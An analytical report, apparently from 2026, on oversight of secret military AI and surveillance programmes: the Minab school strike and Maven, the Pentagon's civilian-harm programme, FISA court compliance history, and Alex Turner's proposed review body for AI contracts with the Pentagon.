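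Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so Amodei would probably have had to say the same whether or not Claude had processed the school's file. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). That may be true, especially if the mistake was already in the database. But Palantir has a large contract to protect, and its statement is hard to assess without knowing which logs, if any, it examined.

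In March, 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth what role AI had played in "selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations", and which Palantir tools the military had used, The National reported. Four kinds of record would answer most of their questions about Minab.

| Record | What it would settle | What reporters have learned |
|---|---|---|
| The target file, with the date of each edit | When anyone last confirmed what the building was | The entry was out of date and coded as military |
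| The output of Maven and any model inside it | Whether software proposed or ranked the school, and whether users saw the warnings | Investigators cited overreliance on AI |
| Notes of human checks | Who looked at recent images and the list of protected sites, and for how long | Commanders bypassed warnings about old data |
| Approvals | Who approved the strike, when, and on what information | Senior commanders approved it |

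The dates matter because files can change after a disaster. An investigator would want the version of the school's file that officers saw on 28 February, ideally from a log that nobody could alter unnoticed, and the files of other targets from the same day. If commanders bypassed the same warning on 300 of those files, the school strike was the worst result of a general practice, whereas a bypassed warning on the school's file alone would be a much narrower failure.

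Approval records would also need to include more than a signature. Rozouvan spoke with Palantir representatives in May and reported in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that parts of the software behind Maven can be automated until a person approves a target and the system connects it to a weapon. No public evidence indicates that the military used the software this way at Minab.

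### How evidence of civilian deaths normally comes out

After a notable strike, the American military normally carries out a battle damage assessment in three stages. The first two establish whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened. Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered the third stage for Minab by early July, and that this was unprecedented for a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because agencies that may have had a role in the strike should not examine it. That concern is reasonable, since the DIA's database was part of the problem, but one source said that both reviews could have gone ahead together.

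When someone alleges that a strike harmed civilians, the responsible command assesses whether the allegation is likely to be true, and it may order a formal investigation with interviews. The U.S. military has handled the results in different ways. In August 2021 an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul. The Pentagon at first defended the strike but accepted responsibility in less than a month. After a 2017 strike on al-Jinah in Syria, a general briefed invited reporters on an inquiry that had found the attack lawful and counted one dead civilian. Airwars later wrote that the military had released neither the investigation nor a transcript of the briefing.

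Although the Minab investigator came from outside Central Command, the report went to Central Command, which carried out the strike and has held the evidence about it since April. CNN's sources said the command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, even though commanders still bombing Iran could have used the information to avoid similar mistakes.

Section 1057 of the 2018 defence act also requires a yearly report to Congress and the public on civilian casualties. Officials told The Intercept that the latest report went to members of Congress on 11 August but had not been released publicly, and that it covers only 2025 (*Total Whitewash*, 2026). Minab should therefore appear in next year's report at the earliest. The new report counts 153 civilians killed in the 2025 campaign in Yemen, and 15 cases there are still under review. The Yemen Data Project counted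 at least 238 killed. One of the officials said that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one.

These staff cuts make it harder to interpret Cooper's testimony in May that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" used in Iran. The low number might mean that the force had been extraordinarily careful, or that almost nobody was assigned to look for more cases. Airwars recorded reports of civilian harm every day from the start of the war to the first ceasefire on 8 April. On 14 May, Cooper said that the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals, according to The Intercept (2026).

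### The inspector general's report of May 2026

The Pentagon's watchdog, the DoD Inspector General (2026), had completed an evaluation of the civilian-harm programme the day before. The programme began in August 2022, when the Pentagon adopted a plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions to finish by the end of September 2025. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four. It had hired specialists, written policies and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which federal law requires.

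That month the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating or heavily cutting the centre. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the programme stopped anyway. The steering committee had not met since December 2024. The Army ended funding for a database for recording civilian-harm incidents in a standard form, after developers had completed three of the five releases planned before launch. One command had lost most of its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025. None of the 11 objectives was complete by the deadline.

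The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with its civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have and follow. Some accounts of the report describe a stronger finding, that the Pentagon is breaking the law. The under secretary for policy partly agreed with the recommendations but saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. The Joint Staff wanted the report to state that components were still meeting their legal duties. The inspector general replied that the Joint Staff had given no additional evidence for its objections, and left the recommendations unresolved.

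The evaluation is good evidence about the programme because the evaluators work inside the department and published conclusions that senior officials disputed. They also said they had little trust in the department's tracking tool. Components reported their own progress in it, and one policy official called it incomplete and inaccurate. The public version omits some unclassified passages because the Pentagon marked them as unsuitable for release outside the executive branch.

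The evaluation did not examine Minab, so it cannot show that the cuts caused the strike. Wes Bryant, who led a branch at the protection centre, told AP that the cuts stopped the centre from updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites the military should not hit. But he also said the lists were known to be out of date before the cuts. The 2019 note and the wrong database entry also predate the cuts. A fully staffed centre might have caught the error, but it might not have reached this entry in time.

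### What outsiders could reconstruct

AP's reporters interviewed American officials, human rights workers and a Minab resident who passed on several families' accounts, and compared what they heard with video, satellite images and lists of the dead. Their account covers both the school and the Pentagon, where one anonymous official told them that an analyst had identified the school seven years earlier. Airwars had a narrower aim and spent months finding out who had died. It identified 26 school staff and five parents among the 34 dead adults, and published the victims' names and ages.

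Anyone can check Airwars' list name by name, for instance by showing that a listed child is alive, but readers cannot check what AP's anonymous official said in this way. AP took its final death toll from Airwars, so it does not independently confirm Airwars' count. Both found that the school had called parents to collect their children. Neither could visit the site because Iran kept out most foreign journalists. Iran also shut down the internet. Families feared punishment for speaking, while the government used the dead children in its propaganda.

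Even so, the physical evidence of American responsibility is strong. Satellite images and verified videos assembled by the New York Times indicate that a precision weapon hit the school around the time of the attacks on the base. Radio Zamaneh reported that several independent experts identified the munition in the videos as most likely a Tomahawk, and that remnants found at the site were consistent with one. Of the countries fighting that day, only the United States had Tomahawks. All this evidence would be very unlikely if Iran had hit its own school.

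The same evidence cannot show how the school became a target. A missile would have left the same crater whether an old database entry led to the strike, Maven mislabelled the building, or an officer knowingly ordered an attack on a school. The names of the dead establish the scale of the harm and that the victims were civilians, but they are not evidence of what officers knew.

Imagery does help answer one question about the decision, whether a check would have revealed the mistake. The fence and the separate entrance had been visible for about ten years, and the school had a public website. The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions, including verifying their targets, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to do so. A court would still need to know what information the officers had and how much time they had to use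 it. A United Nations fact-finding group has begun its own inquiry, according to Middle East Eye, but it will lack the same files unless the US government supplies them.

### How to read the silence

Two 1981 economics papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, examine what an audience should conclude when someone who could prove a fact stays silent. They consider a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it for free. The seller of the best product will prove it. Buyers then know that any silent seller has something worse, so the seller of the second-best product gains by speaking too. The same reasoning applies to each next-best seller until only the seller of the worst product has nothing to gain from speaking, so buyers can treat silence as an admission that the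 product is the worst.

This result requires buyers to know that the seller has the information and could release it. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that if some sellers may have no information, those with bad news can keep quiet and pass for them. Buyers then have some reason to distrust silence but can't assume the worst. Classification has a similar effect, because an outsider cannot tell whether officials are unable to release a report or would rather not.

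The more often secrecy prevents a military from publishing good findings, the less its silence suggests a bad one. Suppose, as an invented example, that an inquiry is equally likely to find that staff followed the rules (a good finding) or broke them (a bad one). The military never releases bad findings, and it can release good ones without exposing secrets 60% of the time. Out of 100 inquiries, it publishes 30 good findings and withholds 20 good and 50 bad ones. Silence therefore raises the chance of a bad finding from 50% to about 71%, or 50 out of 70. If secrecy never blocked publication, the military would publish all 50 good findings, and silence would mean the finding was bad. If secrecy blocked nine good findings in ten, silence would raise the chance of a bad finding only to about 53%.

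Bad findings from real militaries sometimes come out, as in the Kabul case, so assuming they never do is too strong. If the military in the example released 30% of its bad findings, the probability of a bad finding, given silence, would be about 64%.

In early March, the Pentagon could plausibly explain its silence about the Minab strike by saying that it did not yet know what had happened. That explanation has been much weaker since April, when the investigator submitted the report. Secrecy is also a weaker reason for not informing Congress than for not informing the public, because members of the armed services committees can lawfully read classified reports.

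But the silence is weak evidence about AI. An honest report would probably confirm that an American missile hit the school, which the president has publicly doubted. Officials had reason to fear contradicting him. In 2025 a DIA assessment undercut his claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. The Pentagon might therefore withhold the report whether investigators blamed Maven, cleared it or barely mentioned it.

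### The argument over release

The official who defended the delay to CNN said that Central Command needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. This argument has some merit, because investigators in a hurry might blame the last officer to approve the target and miss the analysts and database managers who had left the entry wrong since 2019. Investigators may also need to protect the rights of people who could face discipline. Some details in the report probably should stay secret while the war continues, such as how the United States finds missile sites, which other targets are in the database, and the names of the officers involved.

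The senators replied in their letter of 13 July that there was "no justification for withholding an unclassified accounting of what happened". They gave the Pentagon a week to provide Congress with the full investigation, a version suitable for the public, a plan to prevent it from happening again, and a briefing. All 25 signatories were from the Democratic side, but Mike Rounds, a Republican on the armed services and intelligence committees, also told AP that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report.

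The senators have the better argument about an unclassified summary. The Pentagon could state that its missile hit the school, give the age of the intelligence, and say whether staff saw a warning and whether AI proposed the target. Iran already knows where the missile landed, and newspapers have printed most of the rest. Publishing how Maven ranks targets would be riskier, but a summary would not need to include that.

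Senators from both parties had already tried to get the files by limiting Hegseth's travel funds. Their draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill, filed in June, would let his office spend no more than 25% of those funds until he submits unredacted civilian-harm investigations with all their supporting documents, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). The demand covers Minab and three strikes in Yemen in April 2025. Because it includes supporting documents, Congress might receive the target file and Maven's output as well as the investigator's conclusions, but the material would go only to Congress. The bill was not yet law in early December.

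## The secret court that checks NSA surveillance

American judges review some military surveillance, though they do not routinely review air strikes. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States, is part of the Pentagon. Since 1978, a secret court has enforced rules on the surveillance the NSA conducts on American soil or through American companies. The court does not supervise most of what the NSA collects abroad by its own means. Officials have declassified several of the court's opinions, so outsiders can compare what the NSA told the judges with what it was doing at the time, which is possible for few secret programmes.

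### How the court works

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has eleven federal district judges, whom the chief justice selects. Congress created it in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), after investigators found that intelligence agencies had spied on American activists and politicians. In the court's original type of case, the government asks to wiretap one person, and a judge must find probable cause that the person is a foreign power or its agent. The target does not know about the case, and usually nobody argues against the government.

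Section 702, which Congress added to the act in 2008, works on a much larger scale. It lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies without a separate order for each target. The government estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025. When an American writes to a target, the agencies collect that message too. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies, describes a yearly cycle:

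1. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the court certifications, which describe the kinds of intelligence they want, such as information about terrorism or foreign governments. They attach rules for choosing targets, for handling Americans' information and for searching the collected data, along with sworn statements from the heads of the agencies.
2. A judge decides whether the rules satisfy the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The judge also considers how well the agencies followed the rules in the past.
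3. The judge can approve the package for up to a year, refuse it or demand changes. In February 2025, the court refused a new certification on drug trafficking because the NSA and CIA rules lacked a stricter test for information about Americans. It approved a corrected version in April.
4. During the year, the government must tell the court and Congress about every compliance incident it identifies, meaning a recorded breach of a rule. Justice Department lawyers review the NSA's targeting decisions to find such breaches. The judge can demand explanations and can limit or end the surveillance.

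Outside lawyers have had a regular role only since 2015. The court can appoint an amicus curiae ("friend of the court"), who is a lawyer or technical expert with a security clearance. It normally should do so when a case raises a new or significant legal question. The amicus can argue for privacy but does not represent the people under surveillance. Goitein (2026), a surveillance-law specialist at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, told Congress that in too many cases the court still hears only from the government.

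The executive branch decides which parts of an opinion to declassify. Under a 2024 law, it has 180 days to review any opinion that contains a significant interpretation of law. Officials published the court's March 2025 opinion on Section 702 after 178 days.

### The telephone alert list

In May 2006 the court began letting the NSA collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, under a different part of FISA. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. Analysts could search the records only with a phone number that they had "reasonable articulable suspicion" about, meaning specific facts that linked it to a terrorist group. The court renewed its permission about every 90 days, relying on sworn statements that the NSA was following this rule.

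The NSA also kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts, and its computers compared incoming records with the list every day. According to government figures in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's order of 2 March 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list (11%) had met the standard as of 15 January 2009.

Justice Department lawyers found the problem almost by chance. The alert list came up on 9 January at an NSA briefing they attended about the phone records, according to the government's memorandum to the court (U.S. government, 2009). They notified the court six days later. On 28 January the court demanded explanations from senior officials, including the director of the FBI and the NSA's inspector general, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re production of tangible things*.

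The NSA explained that some of its staff had thought the rule applied only to stored records, not to new ones as they arrived. Judge Reggie Walton of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found this hard to believe and concluded that the safeguards had never worked effectively. He let the NSA go on collecting records but took away its power to decide which numbers met the standard. The government now had to ask a judge before searching with a particular number, except in a life-threatening emergency. On 30 April, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports, the NSA told the Justice Department that it had found analysts still searching and storing the records in forbidden ways. The court gave the NSA back its power to approve numbers that September.

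### Bundled emails

The 2011 failure concerned Section 702. The NSA got about 9% of its internet communications under that law through "upstream" collection, its term for collecting from the cables that carry internet traffic. The equipment often could not pick out a single email and instead captured a "transaction", which might be a whole screen of someone's inbox. If one message on the screen mentioned a target's address, the NSA kept all of them, including emails between Americans who had nothing to do with the target.

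The government asked the court to renew its certifications in April 2011 without mentioning the problem. It first admitted the problem in a letter on 2 May, according to the list of filings in emptywheel's *The 2011 Disclosures* (2013). The court asked for details, and NSA staff reviewed a random sample of about 50,000 transactions by hand. From this sample, the court estimated that the NSA was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year. The court had not known to ask for such a sample in earlier years, though the NSA could have drawn one.

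Judge John Bates of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved most of the government's request on 3 October 2011. But he found the collection of bundled messages "deficient on statutory and constitutional grounds" and wrote that it was "fundamentally different from what the court had been led to believe". A footnote in his opinion said this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a major programme. One of the earlier two concerned the phone records, and the other was still secret when officials released the opinion, as Mother Jones reported in *Court Slams NSA for "Third Instance in Less Than Three Years"* (2013). Lawfare, a national security law site, noted that Bates gave the government credit for disclosing its own error.

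The government had 30 days to fix the problem or stop. It wrote new rules, which a later opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court summarises. The NSA had to separate the transactions most likely to contain domestic messages from the rest of its data. If a message in a bundle did not involve the target and came from or went to an American, analysts could use it only to prevent an immediate threat to life. The NSA could normally keep upstream data for only two years, down from five. Bates approved these rules on 30 November.

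The 2011 rules forbade NSA analysts from searching upstream data for information about Americans, but in 2016 the government told the court that analysts had been doing so far more often than it had disclosed. The next year the NSA stopped collecting messages that merely mentioned a target.

### What the 2013 leaks added

The judges knew of both failures long before the public did. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had copied. In one of them, the court ordered the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. Three months earlier, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, had told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans.

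Snowden's documents showed that the bulk collection existed, but most of what the public knows about the two failures comes from the court's own papers. Officials declassified them in August and September 2013, about four and a half years after Walton's order, in response to lawsuits and on President Obama's instructions.

The leaks also revealed that the court had accepted almost everyone's phone records as "relevant" to terrorism investigations. No compliance report would have flagged this interpretation, because an agency can follow a rule perfectly and still act unlawfully if the judges who approved the rule misread the law. Once the programme was public, the American Civil Liberties Union could challenge it in a court that heard both sides, and in 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the statute did not authorise it. Congress ended the bulk collection that year and, in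 the same law, gave the secret court its outside lawyers. Officials said the leaks also helped terrorists and foreign governments avoid surveillance. This is plausible, but most of the evidence is secret.

### Whether fewer searches mean better compliance

The government now publishes figures on Section 702 every year, and those about the FBI attract the most attention. The FBI is not part of the Pentagon, but it receives some of the data, covering about 3% of targets in 2025. Its staff can search this data for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant.

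| Twelve months to November | What the FBI counted | Searches for Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Every search | 3,394,053 |
| 2022 | Every search | About 204,000 |
| 2022 | Each search term once | 119,383 |
| 2023 | Each search term once | 57,094 |
| 2024 | Each search term once | 5,518 |
| 2025 | Each search term once | 7,413 |

The 2021 total comes from MeriTalk and the higher 2022 total from Fox News, both reporting official figures. The rest of the series comes from ODNI. The FBI at first counted every search, so a name that agents entered 20 times added 20 to the total, but it now counts that name once. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, objects that the new method leaves out repeat searches.

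For 2022, the new method gives a total about 41% lower than the old one, but this explains little of the overall fall. Searches fell by 94% from 2021 to 2022 under the old method, and by another 94% from 2022 to 2025 under the new one. Large batches also distort the totals. If agents run 50 search terms together and only one belongs to an American, the FBI counts all 50. About 1.9 million of the 2021 searches came from an effort to find possible victims of foreign hackers.

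The fall is therefore real, but the totals do not show how many searches broke the rules. FBI systems used to include Section 702 data in a search unless the user excluded it. Staff now have to choose to include it, write down their reasons and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. These steps probably stopped many improper searches but may also have stopped some useful ones. Several officials told the Justice Department's inspector general that they feared staff were no longer running searches they should run.

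That interview evidence appears in the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), which provides better evidence on compliance than the totals do. Justice Department lawyers review every FBI search that the bureau identifies as involving an American. They reported far fewer breaches after the 2024 law, and most of the rest were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. The inspector general had only one year of results and declined to conclude that the problem was over.

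The FBI's history justifies that caution. For several years after 2008, reviewers found no significant problems with its searches. From about 2016 they found many, and in 2018 the court held that the FBI's search procedures, as staff applied them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. Misuse may have been rare at first, or the reviewers may have missed it.

According to the Brennan Center, the FBI had a filtering tool in 2024 that let staff look for Americans' messages without following the rules for searches, and nobody audited those searches. The Center argues that the reported improvement "cannot be taken at face value". If searches made with the tool were also missing from the published totals, the 2024 figure is too low.

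The NSA has made counting mistakes too. It first reported 9,707 approved search terms for Americans in 2018 (a total that includes the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center), but the corrected figure was 13,892. ODNI attributes the errors to how staff classified terms, training and the counting method. The Justice Department checked the terms the NSA had missed and found that they met the legal standard. The mistake appears to have been unintentional, but nobody discovered it until 2022.

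### Did the court succeed or fail?

Defenders of the system can point out that it found these breaches and corrected them. The lawyers who learned about the alert list reported it within a week. In 2011 the government admitted facts that put a valuable programme at risk, which an agency trying to deceive the court would be less likely to do. Both times, the judge imposed restrictions that made the NSA's work harder. The inspector general also credits oversight with exposing the FBI's improper searches.

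Critics see the same events as proof that the judges depend on the government's account. The NSA misused the alert list for more than two and a half years while officials swore that the agency was following the rules, and the court kept renewing the agency's permission. In both cases the judges learned of the problem from the government. Walton told the *Washington Post* in 2013 that the court had to rely on the information it received and could not investigate breaches on its own.

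The critics are right that a yearly approval alone is weak evidence of compliance, because the court approved these programmes in years when the NSA was breaking the rules. The incident reports are better evidence because they are unfavourable to the agency that supplies them. They show that the government reports at least some serious breaches once its lawyers notice them. But they give only a minimum number of breaches, and the two sides disagree mainly about how many more went unnoticed or unreported.

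Biologists estimate how many fish they have not caught by netting the same lake twice, and auditors can use the same method (called capture-recapture). Suppose two teams independently review the same searches. One finds 40 breaches, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team therefore caught 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If it catches 60% of all breaches, its 30 imply a total of about 50. Together the teams found 46, so they probably missed about four. If only six breaches were on both lists, the second team's catch rate would be 15% and the estimated total 200. The teams would have found 64 and missed about 136. (These figures are invented.)

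The Justice Department and the FBI's internal audit office have both been reviewing every FBI search for Americans. The inspector general thought this could waste effort and wanted the two offices to divide the work better. Dividing it makes sense for an audit office with more than a dozen vacancies, but the offices would benefit from keeping some overlap, so that they can estimate what they miss. The estimate would still be too low if both overlooked the same difficult cases, and neither office can find a search missing from the FBI's logs.

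### The secret opinion of March 2026

Congress extended Section 702 by 45 days in April 2026 but did not renew it, and the law expired on 12 June. Collection continues because existing orders remain valid until their own end dates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court approved another year of surveillance on 17 March, so collection can continue until March 2027. After that, the government will generally need a separate order for each target unless Congress restores the law.

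The administration wants Section 702 restored. It says more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the provision, Michigan Public (2026) reports. Supporters hoped to add an extension to the annual defence bill, but negotiators had not settled the matter by 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

The court opinion that allows the surveillance to continue is secret. The public learned of it on 9 April, when the *New York Times* reported that the judge had renewed the programme but objected to tools that analysts use to process raw messages, as The American Prospect (2026) recounts. The judge objected to tools at the FBI, the NSA and other agencies, according to The Washington Times (2026). Wyden (2026), a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee who has read the opinion, wrote in a letter to other senators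 that the court had "found major compliance problems". The Brennan Center, relying on press reports, describes the tools as similar to the one that the FBI stopped using after 2024.

The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to release the opinion by 15 May. Wyden told colleagues in June that it had refused. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the 180-day deadline for the declassification review fell in mid-September and that the opinion was still secret almost two weeks later. Laperruque (2026) argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the administration is breaking the law to hide its misconduct. EPIC sued for the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act on 24 November.

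Officials can redact the parts of the opinion that may deserve secrecy, such as descriptions of the tools that could help foreign targets avoid them. They did this with the 2025 opinions, including one in which the court refused the government's request. Secrecy alone is therefore a weak explanation for withholding the whole document, and the delay makes it somewhat more likely that the findings are embarrassing. The administration also has a political reason to wait, because Congress is deciding whether to restore the law and whether to require a warrant for searches about Americans.

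### The privacy board, AI and purchased data

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effects on privacy, can examine questions that never reach the court. Its members have security clearances and publish unclassified reports. In January 2014 a majority of the board concluded that the phone-records programme lacked a legal basis. The board also found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. The court had never weighed that second point in public, and outsiders probably could not have established it without secret files.

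The board lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed its three Democratic members and left only one of its five seats filled. In May 2025 Walton, the judge from the alert-list case, ruled that Trump had unlawfully removed two of them, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold. The board still released a review that September. According to ODNI, the review found that intelligence agencies had updated their policies to match a 2022 presidential order on privacy. It covered policies, guidance and training, but not what analysts did.

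The board held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism in 2024, but the forum did not involve examining an agency's files. The court's yearly review could cover AI tools that process Section 702 data, but the existing rules are poorly suited to them. The agencies must record each search term that identifies an American. If an analyst asked a model to read 10,000 intercepted messages and list everyone who seems to be raising money for a protest movement, the request would contain no American's name. The log might therefore contain no record of a search about an American, even if the answer named 50 of them. Press accounts of the March 2026 opinion describe filtering tools but do not make clear whether any of them uses AI.

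Purchased data mostly falls outside the court's yearly review, which covers what agencies obtain from companies under Section 702. An agency that buys phone locations from a broker needs no certification and has no incidents to report to the judges. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon restricts some uses of such data, but the company has to detect breaches and enforce the terms itself. In November, more than 25 civil society groups asked Congress to stop agencies from avoiding the warrant requirement by buying data.

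## Proposals for reviewers with security clearances to report on secret programmes

The surveillance court's judges and the privacy board's members read secret files on behalf of people who cannot. Most military AI programmes have no such reader outside the executive branch. Citizens, most legislators, allied governments and the engineers who build the models have to decide how far to trust programmes whose records they will never see. They have to rely on reviewers with clearances, who need enough access to find a breach and legal permission to tell uncleared people about it. In 2026 a former Google researcher proposed placing such reviewers inside AI companies, and a group of academics proposed making the military's own reviewers answer to legislators.

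### A review body inside the supplier

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind until June 2026, wrote a proposal while Google was negotiating with the Pentagon. Turner later published it as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026), in a form that any AI company could adopt. A company that adopted it would refuse to supply AI for attacks without "appropriate human control" over each engagement. It would also refuse to let governments use its AI to turn bulk data, including purchased data, into profiles of people whom nobody has individually identified as subjects of investigation. Turner's definition of human control is stricter than the Pentagon's. A system does not meet Turner's definition if it recommends targets too quickly for anyone to evaluate properly, even if a person approves each one.

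A seven-member Defense AI Review Body would judge contracts against these limits. The company's chief scientist would appoint at least four members from AI research, two from teams that work on government contracts, and one from another field, such as the law of war. If a contract might involve targeting or profiling, the body would have ten working days to review it before signature and could extend the review by ten more. If it issued no finding in that time, the contract could go ahead.

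Only two or three of the seven members would hold Top Secret clearances. Turner wants most of the body to be uncleared so that secrecy rules do not bind the majority. The cleared members would examine the secret details of a deployment and write an unclassified summary for their colleagues, giving their verdict and as much of their reasoning as they could. All seven would then discuss it. If a majority doubted the summary, the body could appoint another cleared person, possibly from outside the company, to review the deployment separately. This second review would add little if the Pentagon showed the new reviewer the same selection of files.

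The body could not block a contract. The chief scientist or the chief executive could override a finding of non-compliance, but would have to explain the decision to the body in writing within 30 days. A yearly report to all the company's AI staff would give the number of overrides, who made them, and whether the body still disagreed. It would also give the number of contracts that the full body could not assess because of secrecy.

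The override count is hard to interpret alone. Suppose a report lists 40 reviews, six findings of non-compliance, no overrides, and 25 contracts that the full body could not properly assess. Staff could infer that executives had acted on all six objections, and that most of the members knew little about most of the contracts. If the body had made no findings of non-compliance, staff could learn almost nothing from the absence of overrides.

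To close the body, executives would have to give all AI staff 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings. They would have to do the same if they cut its budget or left a seat empty for more than 30 days. A similar rule might have revealed that the Pentagon's Responsible AI council had stopped meeting for months.

The findings would stay confidential. A company lawyer would attend the discussions so that the company could claim attorney-client privilege, which it could waive when it wanted to show a court how careful it had been. Turner presents this as a benefit to the company, but it makes any finding the company releases weaker evidence, because the company could withhold unfavourable ones. The arrangement may also fail in court. American judges do not treat a discussion as privileged just because a lawyer was present, and they rarely let a party rely on the helpful part of a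 privileged record while hiding the rest.

### Contracts that allow all lawful uses

If a customer insists on "all lawful use", Turner proposes that the company ask for the legal memoranda explaining why the intended uses are lawful, and for any legal weapons review. The body's cleared members and the company's general counsel would read these documents. A neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would then check compliance.

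The memoranda might show, for example, that government lawyers consider it lawful to have a model search purchased phone location data for people who attended a protest. The company could then decide whether to supply a model for that purpose, instead of learning of that interpretation years later from a leak. But a memorandum shows only what the lawyers permitted, so the company would still need the auditor to find out what analysts did. Turner does not specify which records the auditor would see or what happens if the two sides cannot agree on an auditor.

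The company would also have to keep the technical ability to suspend the service within 72 hours of finding good reason to suspect a violation. That power, like OpenAI's control over its safety stack, is hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic.

### Google's response

In March 2026 Turner suggested to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. According to Turner's essay *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Hassabis asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it. Some of their subordinates seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months, and the senior staff never gave one.

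Later that month Google signed a contract that, as Turner wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), gives it no veto over how the Pentagon uses its AI. Turner left on 9 June and concluded in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that society needs "review bodies that cannot be quietly dissolved".

This is one side's account, and Turner warns that readers cannot verify its descriptions of private conversations. Google has not publicly explained what happened to the proposal. In October a spokesperson told the BBC that the company follows "a consistent process for reviewing and entering these contracts", according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

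Google's existing process sometimes leads to a refusal. Turner cites a Bloomberg report that Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest for drone-swarm technology, after an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", so anyone relying on that explanation would not have learned that the review had any effect.

Other employees doubted that any review of secret work could be good enough. In April, more than 600 of them, including Turner, asked Google in a letter to reject all classified work, because harmful uses might otherwise occur without their knowledge. Quartz (2026) reported that the signatories also asked for a standing ethics board, with employees on it, to evaluate military deals.

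Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused the framework, but argues that Google could then have walked away. He also argues that if Google had shown independence earlier, it might have led to a coalition with OpenAI and Anthropic. This is possible, but the government's treatment of Anthropic gave every supplier a reason not to be the first to resist.

### Whether the government could classify a reviewer's verdict

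The framework depends on Turner's legal claim that the cleared members' unclassified summaries and verdicts are the company's own work product and "not subject to government classification authority". If that claim is wrong, the Pentagon could stop an unfavourable verdict from reaching the rest of the body.

The claim is partly right. Under President Obama's order on classification, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. They normally could not classify an engineer's opinion that the company's model confuses trucks with missile launchers if that opinion was based on the company's own tests of a commercial product.

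But the order's rules on derivative classification also bind contractors' employees, and they cover paraphrases of classified facts. Suppose a cleared member writes that a system fails because officers spend four seconds on each target. If the approval times are classified, that sentence is too, even though the member is a company employee writing for colleagues. Sometimes the verdict alone could reveal a secret. For example, if the Pentagon has classified the fact that a programme selects targets, writing that it "fails the targeting standard" would disclose that fact.

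Reviewers would also have signed the government's standard non-disclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, which covers spoken as well as written information. Signers who are unsure whether something is classified must check with an authorised official before telling anyone who lacks permission to know it. Turner's cleared members would also need access to compartmented intelligence, the most restricted kind. To get it, they would have to agree to submit writing related to such intelligence for government review before showing it to anyone without access.

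The Supreme Court has enforced a similar promise. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), it ruled against a former CIA officer who had published a book without the agency's review, although the government conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information.

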